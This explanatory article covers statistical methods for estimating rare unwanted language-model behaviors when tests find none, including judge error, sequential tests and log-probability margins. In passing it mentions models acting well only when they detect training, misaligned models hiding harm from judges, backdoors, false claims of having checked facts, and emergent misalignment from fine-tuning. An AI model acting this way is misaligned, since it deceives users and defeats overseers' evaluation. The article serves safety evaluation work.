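# Measuring Latent Propensities When Observed Rates of a Behavior Are Zero

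## What does it mean to have a tendency that has never been observed?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers test these models for unwanted behavior, such as deceiving a user or explaining how to make a poison, mostly by collecting responses and counting the bad ones. A model's *propensity* for a behavior is how likely it is to show that behavior under a given set of prompts, sampling settings and tools. A model can have a propensity for a behavior that nobody has observed. Developers can find no bad responses in a test even though the propensity is above zero, and can still find none after further training raises it tenfold.

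### How a model comes to have small probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a large set of internal numbers, called *activations*, and uses the last of them to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software uses the probabilities unchanged at temperature 1, while at temperature 0 it always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt gives the same response every time.

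The probability of a whole response x to a prompt c is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) × …

Such products shrink fast, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the response's *log-probability*. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole response would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ and a natural log-probability of about −139. Even an ordinary answer could have a probability this low, so researchers can learn little about a behavior from the probability of one exact wording. They need the total probability of all the responses that show the behavior, and there may be astronomically many.

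The softmax formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens, as a lot of it does, a model has some chance of producing almost any string of text. In that strict sense every model has a tendency to do almost anything, so the word "tendency" is nearly useless without an estimate of how likely the behavior is.

The number is easiest to define for one prompt at a time. The *per-prompt rate* is the probability that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the behavior. Something has to decide whether a response shows it, and that is the *judge*, usually another language model acting as a classifier. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call the per-prompt rate "query-risk" and write it as

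Q(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1], with x sampled from the model's responses to c,

where h is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the name "elicitation probability". They point out that any single response gives only a yes or a no, while the probability behind it is continuous. Two prompts that each drew a polite refusal may differ a thousandfold in how often they would draw something else.

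Angell and colleagues tested whether models that give those refusals also produce harmful answers when sampled many times. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks (wording meant to get around safety training). With one response per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

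These figures describe the *judged rate*, the share of responses that the judge flags. The judge scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off would give different rates. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of prompts would get at least one false flag over 10,000 responses each. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses, so most of Llama's rise is probably real. But the rarer the behavior, the larger the share of the judged rate that could come from the judge's errors.

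### Two checkpoints with a clean record

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. In an invented example, a developer tests two checkpoints of an assistant, one saved before a round of further training and one saved after it. A bad answer is one in which the assistant claims to have checked a fact that it never checked. The developer gives each checkpoint 1,000 ordinary prompts and samples one response to each, and the judge flags none of the responses. The true rates of bad answers are 1 in 100,000 for the earlier checkpoint and 1 in 10,000 for the later one.

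The training made the bad answer ten times as likely, but the test showed no difference, even though it was run correctly. The chance that 1,000 responses from the later checkpoint contain no bad answer is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For the earlier checkpoint it is 99%. In roughly nine tests out of ten, neither checkpoint will give a bad answer. A count of zero does put an upper bound on the rate, but with 1,000 responses that bound is far higher than either checkpoint's rate. At a million responses a day, the earlier checkpoint would produce about ten bad answers and the later one about a hundred.

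### Rare responses and rare prompts

The later checkpoint's rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over prompts, and two different assistants could have it. In one, every prompt has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a bad answer. In the other, 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 never produce a bad answer and the remaining one always does.

How to search for the behavior depends on where the rarity lies. Suppose the developer picks one prompt at random and samples 100,000 responses to it. If the rarity lies in the responses, about ten of them will be bad. If it lies in the prompts, almost certainly none will be, and the developer will have to try other prompts, because sampling that one more won't help.

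Researchers have mostly worked on one of these problems at a time. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and study the spread of responses. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* takes the opposite extreme by setting the temperature to 0, so each prompt has exactly one output and only the draw of the prompt is random. It estimates the probability that a random prompt makes some chosen token the model's top choice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats the two lines of work as complementary, which seems right, since real assistants presumably fall somewhere between the extremes. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no adversarial intent, could shift its per-prompt rate by several orders of magnitude.

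Jones and colleagues have a pair of measures that pull the two cases apart. *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose per-prompt rate exceeds some threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of n prompts gets a single response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the rate for prompt i. Set the threshold at one half and apply both to the imagined assistants over 10,000 random prompts. The aggregate risk is about 63% in either case. The behavior frequency is zero where the risk is spread evenly, and 1 in 10,000 where a rare prompt carries all of it. A report that gives only one of these figures leaves out something a developer would want to know.

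### Why the unseen part matters

Much of the answer is scale. Angell and colleagues calculate that at a million queries a day, a rate of one in a million yields one harmful output a day on average. About 37% of days would still pass without one. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, the same rate would yield more than 2,500 harmful outputs a day on average.

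Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of their work, describes a hypothetical jailbreak that looks useless after failing in thousands of attempts but works after a million.

Larger tests help up to a point. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replaces the old model's last response in past user conversations with one written by a new model. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way, which would be enough to catch the bad answers of both imagined checkpoints. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and warns that a million samples would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

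A behavior's observed rate depends on the conditions of measurement as well as the scale. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before opening it to wide internal use, but the most concerning behaviors appeared only in later, monitored use. Some of the unwanted behaviors found through monitoring, mostly in earlier versions of the model, occurred in less than 0.01% of completions, and others in less than 0.0002% (1 in 500,000). One of them was most common when the model lacked the access it needed for its task or when a fault blocked the work. The average rate across all of Anthropic's internal use would therefore be a poor guide for a customer whose setup always withholds that access.

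ARC lists further ways conditions can change after testing. An attacker may search for the rare prompt, and a model might behave well only when it finds signs that it is in training.

### Propensity and capability

Evaluators usually contrast propensity with capability. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A rule of thumb from the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* is to consider whether knowing about the test would help the score. Knowing that a physics problem is a test does not help anyone solve it, but a system might well change its answer if it knows that a question is testing its honesty.

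An observed rate of zero can mean that a model lacks either the ability or the inclination to do something. A model that cannot write working attack code will never be seen writing any, whatever its inclinations, but this inability rules out the behavior only until the model learns the skill in training.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. The chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model biased toward red objects might have to pick the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the slightest preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a fairly strong preference for red and still choose correctly. Each task thus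 has a band of acceptable levels. The paper models success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower edge of the band and one falling at the upper edge. If the upper edge moves to infinity, the falling curve drops out, which leaves the standard model for capabilities.

They also showed that a propensity can change easily with conditions. They gave twelve models system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that called for a trait at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and then estimated the level from the models' choices. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was 0.9 or higher. A few models barely changed on some traits; Nemo's correlation for introversion was only 0.12. For most of these models, the system prompt is the main thing that determines risk aversion, so a description of a model's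 risk aversion is incomplete without it. The researchers object to single summary scores for a similar reason, since those scores depend on the mix of situations in the benchmark.

Their propensity is a position on a trait scale, not a per-prompt probability. They estimate it from about 250 multiple-choice questions per trait, which works for strong, steady leanings but would not distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

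### Any change, this change, or the rate

A developer with the two imagined checkpoints might want to know any of three things, and could easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The easiest question to answer is whether further training changed the model at all, and it almost certainly did. Training alters the model's internal parameters, and with them the log-probability of nearly every response, so a sensitive comparison can detect a difference from a handful of prompts. The cause may be something harmless, such as shorter answers.

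Determining whether *this tendency* changed is harder. The developer needs a measure that changes when false claims of checking become more likely, but not when only the style changes. A good measure could show that the bad answer had become about ten times as likely without revealing its rate before or after the change.

Measuring the later checkpoint's rate, 1 in 10,000, requires estimating a probability. A shift in the activations, however clear, does not give that probability, and neither does a single bad answer found by a determined search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

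OpenAI graded its simulations in a roughly similar way. It checked whether they had missed any new kind of misbehavior, whether they had predicted the direction of change for known kinds, and how close the predicted rates came to those seen after release. It considers the last test the most demanding. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but occasional errors were far larger. An error of 1.5 would not hide the tenfold gap between the two checkpoints, but a much larger one could.

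A developer choosing between the two checkpoints only needs to know which has the stronger tendency. Deciding whether either is fit to answer a million people a day requires knowing the rate.

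## How much does a count of zero tell us?

A count of zero sets a ceiling on the rate. Suppose each of n independent responses has the same probability p of being bad. The chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 responses the bound is 0.299%, or about 1 in 334. When p is small, the bound is very nearly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p for small p. With ten responses the rule gives 30% where the exact answer is 26%, but with a thousand the difference is negligible.

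*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The exact formula is more useful for very small trials, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for that case.

The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.3% or more, at most about one test in twenty of this size would find no cases. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, which would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test. A developer who already expected a rate near 1 in 10,000 learns almost nothing from 1,000 clean responses, because at that rate about nine in ten such tests would find no cases.

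### Telling the two checkpoints apart

The two imagined checkpoints have rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. This is how they would fare in tests of different sizes, if the judge made no mistakes:

| Responses per checkpoint | Upper bound after a zero | Chance of a zero, earlier checkpoint | Chance of a zero, later checkpoint | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 99% | 90% | practically none |
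| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 90% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 33,000 | 37% | 0.005% | 84% |

The last column is the test's statistical power, which is low in the middle row because the later checkpoint gives only one bad answer on average in 10,000 responses. It has a 63% chance of giving at least one, but one against zero is weak evidence. If the two checkpoints were equally bad, each bad answer would be equally likely to come from either. The chance that all of them came from the later checkpoint first falls below the usual 5% level at five bad answers, when it is 1 in 32. So if the earlier checkpoint gives none, the later one would have to give at least five to show a difference at that level.

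With 100,000 responses each, the expected counts are 1 and 10. A typical result would be enough to show the tenfold difference, though about one test in six would still fail to detect it.

Showing that a rate is low takes even more responses than telling two rates apart. To show that a checkpoint's rate was below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 responses with no bad ones. The earlier checkpoint, whose rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, would produce at least one bad response in a sample that size 95% of the time.

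### Many responses from few prompts

All of this assumes independent responses, and responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general. Suppose a developer draws 100 prompts at random, samples 1,000 responses to each, and finds nothing bad in the 100,000. The rule of three bounds the average rate over those 100 prompts at about 3 in 100,000. But the bound for prompts in general could be as weak as 3 in 100, because if 3% of all prompts produced a bad answer every time, a random draw of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

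Sampling one response to each of 100,000 different prompts would cost about as much and would avoid the problem. If the developer drew the prompts at random from real use, each response would be an independent draw of both prompt and answer, so the bound of 3 in 100,000 would hold however the bad answers were spread across prompts.

Statisticians often express the loss as an effective sample size. With m responses to each prompt, N responses in all and a correlation of ρ between responses to the same prompt, it is

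N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If responses to the same prompt have a correlation ρ of 0.5, 400 responses spread evenly over eight prompts give about as much information as 16 independent responses. A test with a count of zero can't be used to estimate ρ, because every response got the same verdict.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used eight prompts with fifty responses each to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can appear after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples. Three of the eight prompts never drew a misaligned answer from any version of the model, and a single prompt dominated the count of misaligned answers in every version. Nadaf therefore treats the prompt, not the response, as the statistical unit.

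A model that gives no harmful answers to a request in repeated sampling may give some when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each harmful request. For 100 of the requests, they then drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk of a harmful answer, based on importance sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. Phi-4 did so for 5% of the originals and 31% of the rewordings.

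### Testing until the evidence suffices

So far the developer has fixed the number of responses in advance. If the developer instead checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, the rate of false alarms rises above the nominal 5%. This happens because each check is another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, get around this with a betting scheme. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and wagers that two models differ. Both models answer each prompt, and a scoring function gives the answers scores b and b′ between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, turns each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than one half. The bettor's wealth then changes by the factor

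1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the φ terms cancel on average, so no betting strategy can be expected to increase the wealth. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The developer can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and stop when it reaches 20. Dividing each factor by a constant slightly above 1 makes the test ignore shifts smaller than a chosen tolerance.

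The researchers removed the safety training from three small models and compared the toxicity of ten checkpoints of each with the original's. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test flagged even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the test gave a false alarm in at most one of 24 runs. A conventional test repeated after every batch gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the three models. Twenty-four runs per model are too few to show much, and the theorem is the better reason to trust the method. In another experiment, they tuned five versions of Llama, each on a different mixture of ordinary language tasks. All five failed the strictest form of the test, and one became more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

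Toxicity suits the method because its score can drift without any single response being shocking. A rare behavior scored by a yes-or-no judge is a much harder case, because nearly every pair of scores is identical, which makes the factor exactly 1 and leaves the wealth unchanged. A pair in which only one answer is bad multiplies the wealth by less than 2, so reaching 20 takes at least five such pairs, the same number as in the coin argument. The later checkpoint would need about 50,000 prompts to produce five.

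Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which are bad behaviors that only a hidden trigger sets off. They also warn that when a score is only loosely related to the behavior of interest, a change in something else may set off the alarm. An alarm is evidence that the scores shifted, but how strongly it suggests that false claims of checking became more common depends on how well the score tracks them.

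### When the judge is wrong

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking about any zero how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number studied. For language models, the thoroughness of detection depends largely on the judge.

A judge can miss bad responses and it can flag good ones. Let r be the true rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad responses that it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of good responses that it flags). Then

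flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the flagged rate from an imperfect judge overestimates low true rates and underestimates high ones. The flagged rate is correct when the true rate is r = f / (f + 1 − s), where s is the share of bad responses the judge catches and f is the share of good ones it wrongly flags. For a judge that catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones, this is about 1%, far above the true rate of either imagined checkpoint.

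Suppose a judge with the same 0.1% false-positive rate catches every bad answer and grades 100,000 responses from each checkpoint. It would wrongly flag about 100 from each, so with the true cases included, it would flag about 101 from the earlier checkpoint and 110 from the later one. Chance alone would typically move the difference between two such counts by 14 or 15, so the developer couldn't distinguish the nine extra bad answers from noise. Detecting them about 80% of the time would require roughly 1.6 million responses per checkpoint.

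Even 1.6 million samples would help only if the judge erred equally often on both checkpoints. If the further training also changed the assistant's style, so that the judge wrongly flagged 0.11% of the later checkpoint's good answers instead of 0.10%, the number of flags would rise by ten with no change in the behavior. More samples would only make this false result look more certain.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be very low compared with published measurements. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model judges on conversations between people and AI companions. They wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations, depending on the judge. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%. These conversations may be harder to judge than ordinary requests, but even the lowest rate is 30 times higher than 0.1%.

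Other judges mostly miss violations. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested judges on human-rights questions and found that the model Fanar missed about 14 to 20 violations for every compliant answer it wrongly flagged. Adding a few worked examples to its prompt cut the ratio to about five to one. ChatGPT, by contrast, flagged too much. If a developer changes the judge or its prompt between two checkpoints, a difference in the counts may therefore come from that change rather than from the model being tested.

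When the count is zero, the main worry is that the judge missed bad responses. False positives can only add flags, so a count of zero contains none. Misses raise the upper bound on the true rate from 3/n to about 3/(s × n), where n is the number of responses and s is the fraction of bad responses the judge catches. If the judge catches one bad response in five, zero flags in 1,000 responses would allow a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

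In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only when the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded check. Applying the rule of three to the 100 unflagged conversations would have given a reassuring but meaningless upper bound of about 3% on the rate of defective conversations.

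### Scores and cut-offs

When a judge gives scores, a small change in the cut-off can greatly change the judged rate. Nadaf's judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence rule is meant to exclude gibberish, which the judge tends to give a low alignment score.

Across 2,100 responses from one fine-tuned model, the judge gave only ten distinct alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the responses scored either 20 or 30. Only the 20 counts as misaligned, so the reported rate depends mostly on how often the judge gave a 20 rather than a 30, and a slightly stricter judge could change it greatly.

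Nadaf responded by comparing average scores, which a simulation showed to be more reliable than the yes-or-no rate. That works for a model like his, with a misalignment rate of 28%, but it would be useless for the later checkpoint. If one answer in 10,000 fell from 95 to 0, the average would fall by less than 0.01 points. His main measure across the study is the difference in log-probability between selected bad and good answers.

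The judged rates also failed to reproduce a known result. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned, while the same code presented as teaching material mostly does not. Nadaf collected 400 answers from each version of his model. The original gave no misaligned answers, the versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2%, and those trained on the teaching material gave 4.5% to 8.0%, which is the opposite order from the earlier research. With only eight questions and such a coarse judge, I would not read much into either the order or the gap.

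A flag can also be correct but concern a behavior other than the one being measured. A model trained to give reckless financial advice will give more of it, and Nadaf did not want to count that as *broad* misalignment. When he removed answers on the subject of the training data, one model's misalignment rate fell from 33.7% to 22.6%. A developer counting false claims of checking would similarly need to filter out answers that are wrong but make no such claim.

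### Repairing a judged rate

The simplest remedy is to have people read the flagged responses without knowing which checkpoint each came from. In the example with 100,000 responses per checkpoint, they would read about 210 responses in all. If they made no mistakes, the counts would return to about 1 and 10, and the power to 84%. With a false-positive rate of 3%, though, they would have to read about 3,000 flagged responses per checkpoint.

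Reading the flagged responses doesn't reveal the bad answers that the judge missed. The developer could also have people read some unflagged responses, but then the rule of three applies to that sample. If they read 1,000 unflagged responses and found nothing, the judge could still have missed up to about 300 bad answers in the 100,000.

A second judge can do part of the reading by checking the responses that the first one flags. Suppose a cheap judge wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses, and a more thorough one wrongly confirms 1% of those flags. Only about one good response in 100,000 would then be wrongly flagged by both. Requiring both judges to agree also misses more bad responses. If each judge caught 90% of them and their errors were independent, the two together would catch 81%.

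Different judges' errors probably wouldn't be independent. Egami and Shin (2026) note in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that some texts may be hard for every language model. Their method estimates error rates from three or more imperfect judges without human labels, but it assumes that the judges' errors are independent after accounting for the true answer and measurable features of the text, such as its difficulty. They suggest using models from different families and offer tests of the assumption. For rare behaviors, even a small violation would matter. If all the judges wrongly flagged the same harmless response in every 10,000, they would produce as many false flags as the later checkpoint produces bad answers.

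The remaining option is to correct the rate by arithmetic. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

r = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The researcher estimates s and f from a calibration set of responses labeled by both people and the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, because the denominator is near zero.

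Rare behaviors cause trouble even with an excellent judge. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where F is the flagged rate, n the number of judged responses, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of good and bad responses in the calibration set. More judged responses shrink only the first term. When r is tiny the last term almost vanishes, and the result depends on how well the researcher knows f. With f at 0.1% and 10,000 labeled good responses, the middle term alone gives a standard error of about 0.03%, three times the later checkpoint's true rate. Getting it down to a third of the gap between the checkpoints would take about a million labeled responses.

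The correction is practical for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs, and its sensitivity (87.1%) and false-positive rate (3.2%) were estimated from a calibration set of 164 pairs. But the 3.2% is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, which would be far too imprecise for measuring a rate of 0.01%.

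Comparing two checkpoints is easier than measuring either one. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the f in the numerators and leaves the difference in flagged rates divided by s − f. The developer no longer needs to know f precisely, but must assume that s and f are the same for both checkpoints. That assumption could fail if the checkpoints differ in style.

If the judge flags nothing, the correction formula gives a negative rate, which Lee and colleagues would round up to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction of this kind could have recovered the true defect rate from their gate's zeros.

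### Ten thousand tries at the same request

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues shows both how much a small test can miss and how hard it is to interpret a very large one. These are the shares of the 313 requests that drew at least one response judged harmful, for all five models:

| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
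| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The extra responses also separated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had tied with one response per request. With modest numbers of samples, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more. The rest of the ranking stayed the same.

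With so many responses, false flags may account for part of the rise. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, which could distort the estimates, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could hide harmful behavior from the judges. They do not report how often their own judge, a fine-tuned model with about two billion parameters, flags harmless responses.

Olmo's low share limits how often the judge could have wrongly flagged harmless responses. If it did so once in every 50,000 harmless responses, at the same rate for every request, false flags alone would produce all of Olmo's 17.9%. At that error rate, about 68% of requests would still have drawn an actually harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. False flags could therefore explain all of Olmo's rise, but they could explain all of Llama's only if the judge was much worse at classifying Llama's responses.

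The cut-off matters here too. In one of the paper's examples, a response about fake passports opens with a legal warning and then offers "general steps". The judge scored it 0.75, just enough to count as harmful, though readers may disagree about whether it should count.

Even with 10,000 responses to a request, the rate of harmful responses remains quite uncertain. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Olmo gave no flagged response to about 82% of the requests, and for any one of those, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3 in 10,000. For the other 56 or so requests, reading the flagged responses would show how many were really harmful.

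## Can the probability of a chosen bad answer stand in for the behavior?

A developer can measure how likely a bad answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. The developer chooses a bad answer, feeds it to the model after the prompt, and records the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. At each position, the software inserts the next token of the chosen answer instead of sampling one, even if the model gave another token a much higher probability. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. A single pass through the model yields all the probabilities, and their logarithms add up to the answer's log-probability. This number is continuous, so it can change while the count of bad answers stays at zero. For the two imagined checkpoints, the developer might use a question about a museum's opening hours and the answer "The museum opens at nine. I checked its website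 this morning." If neither checkpoint can browse the web, the claim to have checked is false, and the developer can compare the answer's log-probability before and after the further training.

### Five ways to score an answer

| Score | What the developer computes |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | The sum of the bad answer's token log-probabilities |
| Per-token average | That sum divided by the number of tokens |
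| Margin | The bad answer's score minus the score of a matched good answer to the same prompt |
| Lettered choice | The probability of the bad option's letter when the prompt lists a bad and a good answer as A and B |
| Pivotal token | The probability, after a fixed opening, of the token that begins a bad continuation, compared with one that begins a good continuation |

Only the whole-sequence score is the log-probability of a complete answer the assistant could write. It falls with every added token, so it makes long answers look much less likely than short ones. Averaging over tokens removes most of that effect but hides how much the answer's probability has changed. A gain of 0.1 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) makes a 20-token answer about 7 times as likely and a 200-token answer about 500 million times as likely.

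A margin cancels much of the effect of what the two answers share, such as an unusual topic. A lettered choice needs only one token and its probability is easy to read, but it measures which option the model picks from a list, and the model might write something different without the list.

A pivotal token might follow the opening "The museum opens at nine. I", where the developer compares "checked" with "assume". The probability of an opening is the total probability of all responses that begin with it. If the assistant writes this opening in one response out of 1,000, and the probability of "checked" as the pivotal token is one in ten, then 1 in 10,000 responses begin "The museum opens at nine. I checked". This path alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the per-prompt rate, provided that every such response makes a false claim.

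### One wording among very many

Suppose the log-probability of a 40-token bad answer rises from −40 to −35 nats. The answer is now e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, but its probability has risen only from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. At a million responses a day to this one prompt, the developer would still wait more than four million years on average to see that exact answer.

The total probability of all the bad answers need not have risen 148-fold. It could even have fallen. To see how, suppose that only two wordings of the false claim are possible, with these probabilities in responses to one prompt:

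| Wording | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked the website" | 9 in a million | 2 in a million |
| "I have verified this online" | 1 in a million | 98 in a million |
| Either | 10 in a million | 100 in a million |

The behavior has become ten times as likely. A developer who scored only the top wording would measure a 4.5-fold drop, and one who scored only the other wording would measure a 98-fold rise.

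The ratio between the two rates does have an exact relation to the scores:

new rate / old rate = the average of p_new(x) / p_old(x) over bad answers x drawn from the old model

In the example this is 0.9 × 2/9 + 0.1 × 98, which is 10. But a developer who has never seen the old model give a bad answer has none to average over. Averaging changes in log-probability instead of ratios causes a further error, and its direction depends on which checkpoint the answers came from. Bad answers from the earlier checkpoint would show an average fall of 0.9 nats, which suggests that the behavior became less than half as likely. Bad answers from the later one would show an average rise of 4.5 nats, or about 87-fold. The true change always lies between these two averages, so answers taken from a model after training tend to exaggerate the effect of training.

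A fixed answer can still be a convenient proxy, and Jones and colleagues use some in their forecasts of rare behavior. Its usefulness for detecting a shift in a tendency depends on whether its probability changes along with that of the other bad answers.

### Margins in models trained to misbehave

The most detailed evidence comes from Nadaf, whose main measure is a margin. For each prompt, he sampled 96 candidate answers, 32 from each of three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. A judge graded the answers for alignment and coherence. Among pairs of coherent answers, one misaligned and one aligned, whose lengths differed by no more than 96 tokens, he kept the pair with the widest gap in judged alignment. This produced 195 pairs over 75 prompts. He took both answers from the fine-tuned models because an aligned answer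 from the original model would also differ in style, and any training that changed the style would then move the margin.

Nadaf used margins partly because his judge's scores were coarse and its rates failed to reproduce a known result, but his other reasons would apply even with a better judge. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 responses, so its judged rate could not show a small increase from zero. Its margins already ranged from −328 to +133 nats, averaging −79. Because each margin compares two answers to the same prompt, the effects of the prompt's topic and difficulty largely cancel out. A margin is also differentiable, so he could calculate how the first training step would change it.

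Length effects cancel less completely. Nadaf tried limits of 16 and 32 tokens, but they excluded the most clearly misaligned answers, which tend to be long. If training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats, a bad answer 96 tokens longer than its partner would gain almost 10 nats of margin for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

Training on insecure code raised the average margin by 39.5 nats, while training on the control, the same code presented as teaching material, raised it by 35.0. Unlike the judged rates, the margins were in the expected order, but the rise in the control was almost nine tenths as large. At the first training step, ordinary harmless chat raised the margin more than insecure code did.

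An experiment with mixed training data shows how large this background movement can be. Nadaf trained the model on bad data from four domains, and separately on a harmless mixture of the same size and variety. He then compared the log-probabilities of his fixed bad answers with the judge's verdicts on freely written ones:

| Training data | Rise in the fixed bad answers' log-probability | Free responses judged misaligned |
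|---|---|---|
| Bad, four domains | 128.2 nats | 26.9% |
| Harmless, four domains | 115.2 nats | 1.0% |

A rise of 115 nats multiplies a probability by about 10⁵⁰, but the misalignment rate was about 1%, so a developer who saw only the rise would have raised a false alarm. Only the 13-nat difference between the two mixtures could reflect the bad data. Nadaf has not identified the cause of the rest. Style may explain part of it, because all the scored answers came from fine-tuned models and the harmless fine-tuning may have moved the model toward the same way of writing.

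### When the good answer moves

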